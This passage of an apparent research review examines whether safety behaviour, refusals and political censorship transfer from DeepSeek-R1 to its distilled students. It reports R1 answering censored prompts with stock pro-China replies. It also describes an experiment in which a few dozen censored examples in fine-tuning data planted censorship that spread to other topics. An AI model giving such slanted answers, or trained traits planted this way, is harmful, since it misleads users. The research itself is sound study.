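| Recognizing risky content, Chinese | 87.4 | 82.6 | 71.4 | 0.30 | 0.16 to 0.45 |

(R1's rate of harmful replies is uncertain. The first Chinese paper reports 0%, but the averages in the second imply about 0.7%, which would raise the share to 0.55.)

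On every measure, the student's score differed from the base model's in the same direction as the teacher's. This is weaker evidence of inheritance than it looks, because chance would often produce the same pattern on a single measure. If the three scores were unrelated draws from one distribution, the base model's would fall between the other two a third of the time, and the student would appear to have moved toward its teacher the other two-thirds. The base score is subtracted from both the student's and the teacher's, so noise in it shifts both differences the same way, a problem related to the error in change scores. The three rows on open questions in Chinese also come from the same answers, so they aren't independent evidence.

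### Inheritance or a general loss of safety

The problem is larger on AirBench, where R1 and Llama-3.3-70B scored almost the same. A student that only moved toward R1 should have scored between 51.6% and 52.9%. The actual student scored 46.0%, and with 5,694 prompts the shortfall is too large to be chance. Zhou and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning for reasoning weakened Llama's safety training, as earlier research had found with other kinds of fine-tuning.

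A general loss of this size could also explain the student's whole 4.8-point fall on cyberattacks. R1 is much less safe than Llama on that test, so any loss of safety looks like movement toward the teacher. On the code tool, the student became less safe than R1, which again suggests that something besides imitation was involved.

Tests on which the teacher is safer than the base model are more informative, because inheritance and a general loss of safety then predict opposite changes. On the 463 Chinese questions, R1 refused more often than Llama, and the student refused 12 more than Llama, a difference that could easily be chance. Refusals rose from Llama's 192 to the student's 216 on questions about violations of values, toward R1's 250, but fell from 51 to 39 on questions about discrimination, although R1 refused 63. All six R1 students refused fewer discrimination questions than the models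 Zhang and colleagues treat as their bases, so this fall probably reflects the training in general and not R1's own readiness to refuse.

The best evidence for inheritance in these data comes from the multiple-choice questions, which cover five areas of risk. The student's scores moved from Llama's toward R1's in all five. In four, both R1 and the student scored lower than Llama. In the fifth, security requirements for specific services, Llama scored 71.7%, R1 94.9% and the student 88.9%. A general loss of safety can't explain that rise, though the area has only 99 questions.

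A better command of Chinese might explain the student's improvement on the open questions. Zhang and colleagues attribute the improvement to Llama's limited exposure to Chinese before distillation. Training on Chinese text from any competent teacher might have had the same effect. Distinguishing this language effect from inheritance would require a matched control student taught by a different reasoning model.

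The other five R1 students can't be used for the missing comparison because they all have the same teacher. It is also less certain which models they were trained from. Zhang and colleagues compare them with instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models, but B would be wrong for any student that DeepSeek built from the raw pretrained version. If the listed bases are correct, distillation lowered the six students' average refusal rate from 60.7% to 59.4% and their average rate of responsible replies from 55.6% to 50.7%. Both rates moved away from R1's. The average rate of harmful replies fell from 5.6% to 3.1%, toward R1's.

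### Reasoning as a second channel

R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and its students trained on both. This makes it harder to decide which of the two to score when measuring the teacher. Zhou and colleagues found R1's reasoning less safe than its final answers on most of their benchmarks, so a score based only on the answers may understate how much unsafe text the students saw.

*How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) fine-tuned models on safe responses from R1, but the models still gave harmful answers. The paper found five risky patterns in the reasoning that accompanied those responses, including a lack of safety awareness. Discarding every example with such a pattern would have left only 6.6% of the data.

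Two R1 students from different model families also resemble each other in how they decide to refuse. For some prompts, the first sentence of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B's reasoning determined whether it would refuse, even when the alternative first sentences meant nearly the same thing. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found the same pattern in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. In GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model from OpenAI, the decision developed more gradually.

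A common base model can't explain the resemblance between the two students, so R1's data is a plausible source. But the students also share a training recipe, and a comparison with only one outside model is weak evidence. If students of another reasoning model also decided in their first sentence, the habit would be little evidence of R1's influence.

Evidence on other aspects of trustworthiness can be harder to use. *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* studies truthfulness and moral judgment in three small GPT-2 students and three small Qwen students. It describes distillation as a cause of regressions in both qualities, but scores the students only before and after a repair procedure. Without scores for the teachers or for undistilled models of the same size, we can't tell whether the students lost these qualities in distillation, inherited their teachers' faults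 or were too small to do better.

### Censorship that mostly failed to transfer

R1's political censorship is a more distinctive trait than general safety, since most Western models don't have it. Naseh and colleagues collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored. Before testing R1, they removed any prompt that o3-mini, GPT-4o or Llama-3-8B flagged as unsafe, so that the remaining prompts would reflect R1's own censorship more than ordinary safety rules. R1 skipped its reasoning in every censored case. It gave a stock answer favorable to China in 97% of them and refused outright in the rest.

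R1 scores 100% on this test by construction, which could exaggerate the trait. The researchers therefore wrote 30 new questions for each of 96 topics. R1 censored more than 90% of the questions in each of 86 topics, so its tendency to censor is clearly real.

The students' censorship rates on the 10,030 prompts ranged from only 0.15% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama student to 0.30% for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen student. Naseh and colleagues didn't test the base models, but even if those models censored nothing, the students closed at most 0.3% of the gap between base model and teacher.

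However, *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 70-billion-parameter student refuses to discuss topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party that Llama-3.3-70B will discuss. Both findings could be correct, because a model can refuse a handful of topics while answering nearly all of a broad set of questions. Most of the few refusals that Naseh and colleagues found concerned the Tiananmen Square massacre.

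Distillation can transmit censorship, despite the near-zero rates. Naseh and colleagues added R1's censored answers about Taiwan to a set of 1,000 reasoning examples and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the mixture. With 10 censored answers, the student censored 82% of 200 new questions about Taiwan, and with 30 it censored 95.5%. Replacing R1's answers with one fixed refusal sentence raised the rate with 10 examples from 82% to 98.5%. Scores on math and science tests changed little, but the censorship spread to other sensitive topics.

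The released students therefore probably saw very few censored answers. DeepSeek might have used few political prompts, or its filters might have removed answers that lacked reasoning, which would have included nearly all of R1's censored ones. Outsiders can't tell which happened without the data. Either way, the same teacher can produce students with almost none of a trait or nearly all of it, depending on a few dozen examples.

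### What family trees can predict

Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, hosts thousands of them, too many to compare by hand. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (Tamura, Yano and colleagues, 2025) used the recorded ancestry of 2,934 of these models to predict how each would do on about 21,000 questions from six benchmarks.

Their main method gives each model u a list of numbers m_u and each question i a list x_i. The predicted probability that the model answers correctly is σ(m_u · x_i), where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Fitting the lists to known results would work without any knowledge of ancestry. Tamura and colleagues add the penalty

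½ Σ A_uv |m_u − m_v|²,

where the sum runs over pairs of models. A_uv is 1 if a developer made one of the two by fine-tuning or merging the other, and 0 otherwise. The penalty pulls the lists of parents and children together, so a well-tested parent helps to predict a child with few results. (A similar penalty links questions on similar tasks.)

Accounting for ancestry raised the correlation between predicted and actual performance by up to 7–10 percentage points over methods that ignored it. It was especially useful for new models. With as few as 10 scored answers from each model, the predictions were nearly as accurate as the best available.

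This is good evidence that related models perform alike, but not that students inherit from teachers. A parent in this family tree is a model whose weights the child started from or absorbed in a merger. The tree would link DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B to Llama-3.3-70B but not to R1, its teacher. It therefore mostly captures what persists from the base model (the coefficient c in the earlier regression), and it would predict well even if teachers had no influence (b = 0). Also, the benchmarks measure knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following, which may persist differently from sycophancy or refusal.

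Researchers could adapt the method to study transfer. They would need sycophancy or refusal scores for many models, and links from each student to its teacher as well as to its base model. If adding the teacher links improved predictions for held-out students beyond what the base-model links achieve alone, the teacher's score would provide information that the base model's does not. The improvement would still be a correlation, because developers choose which teacher to pair with which base model.
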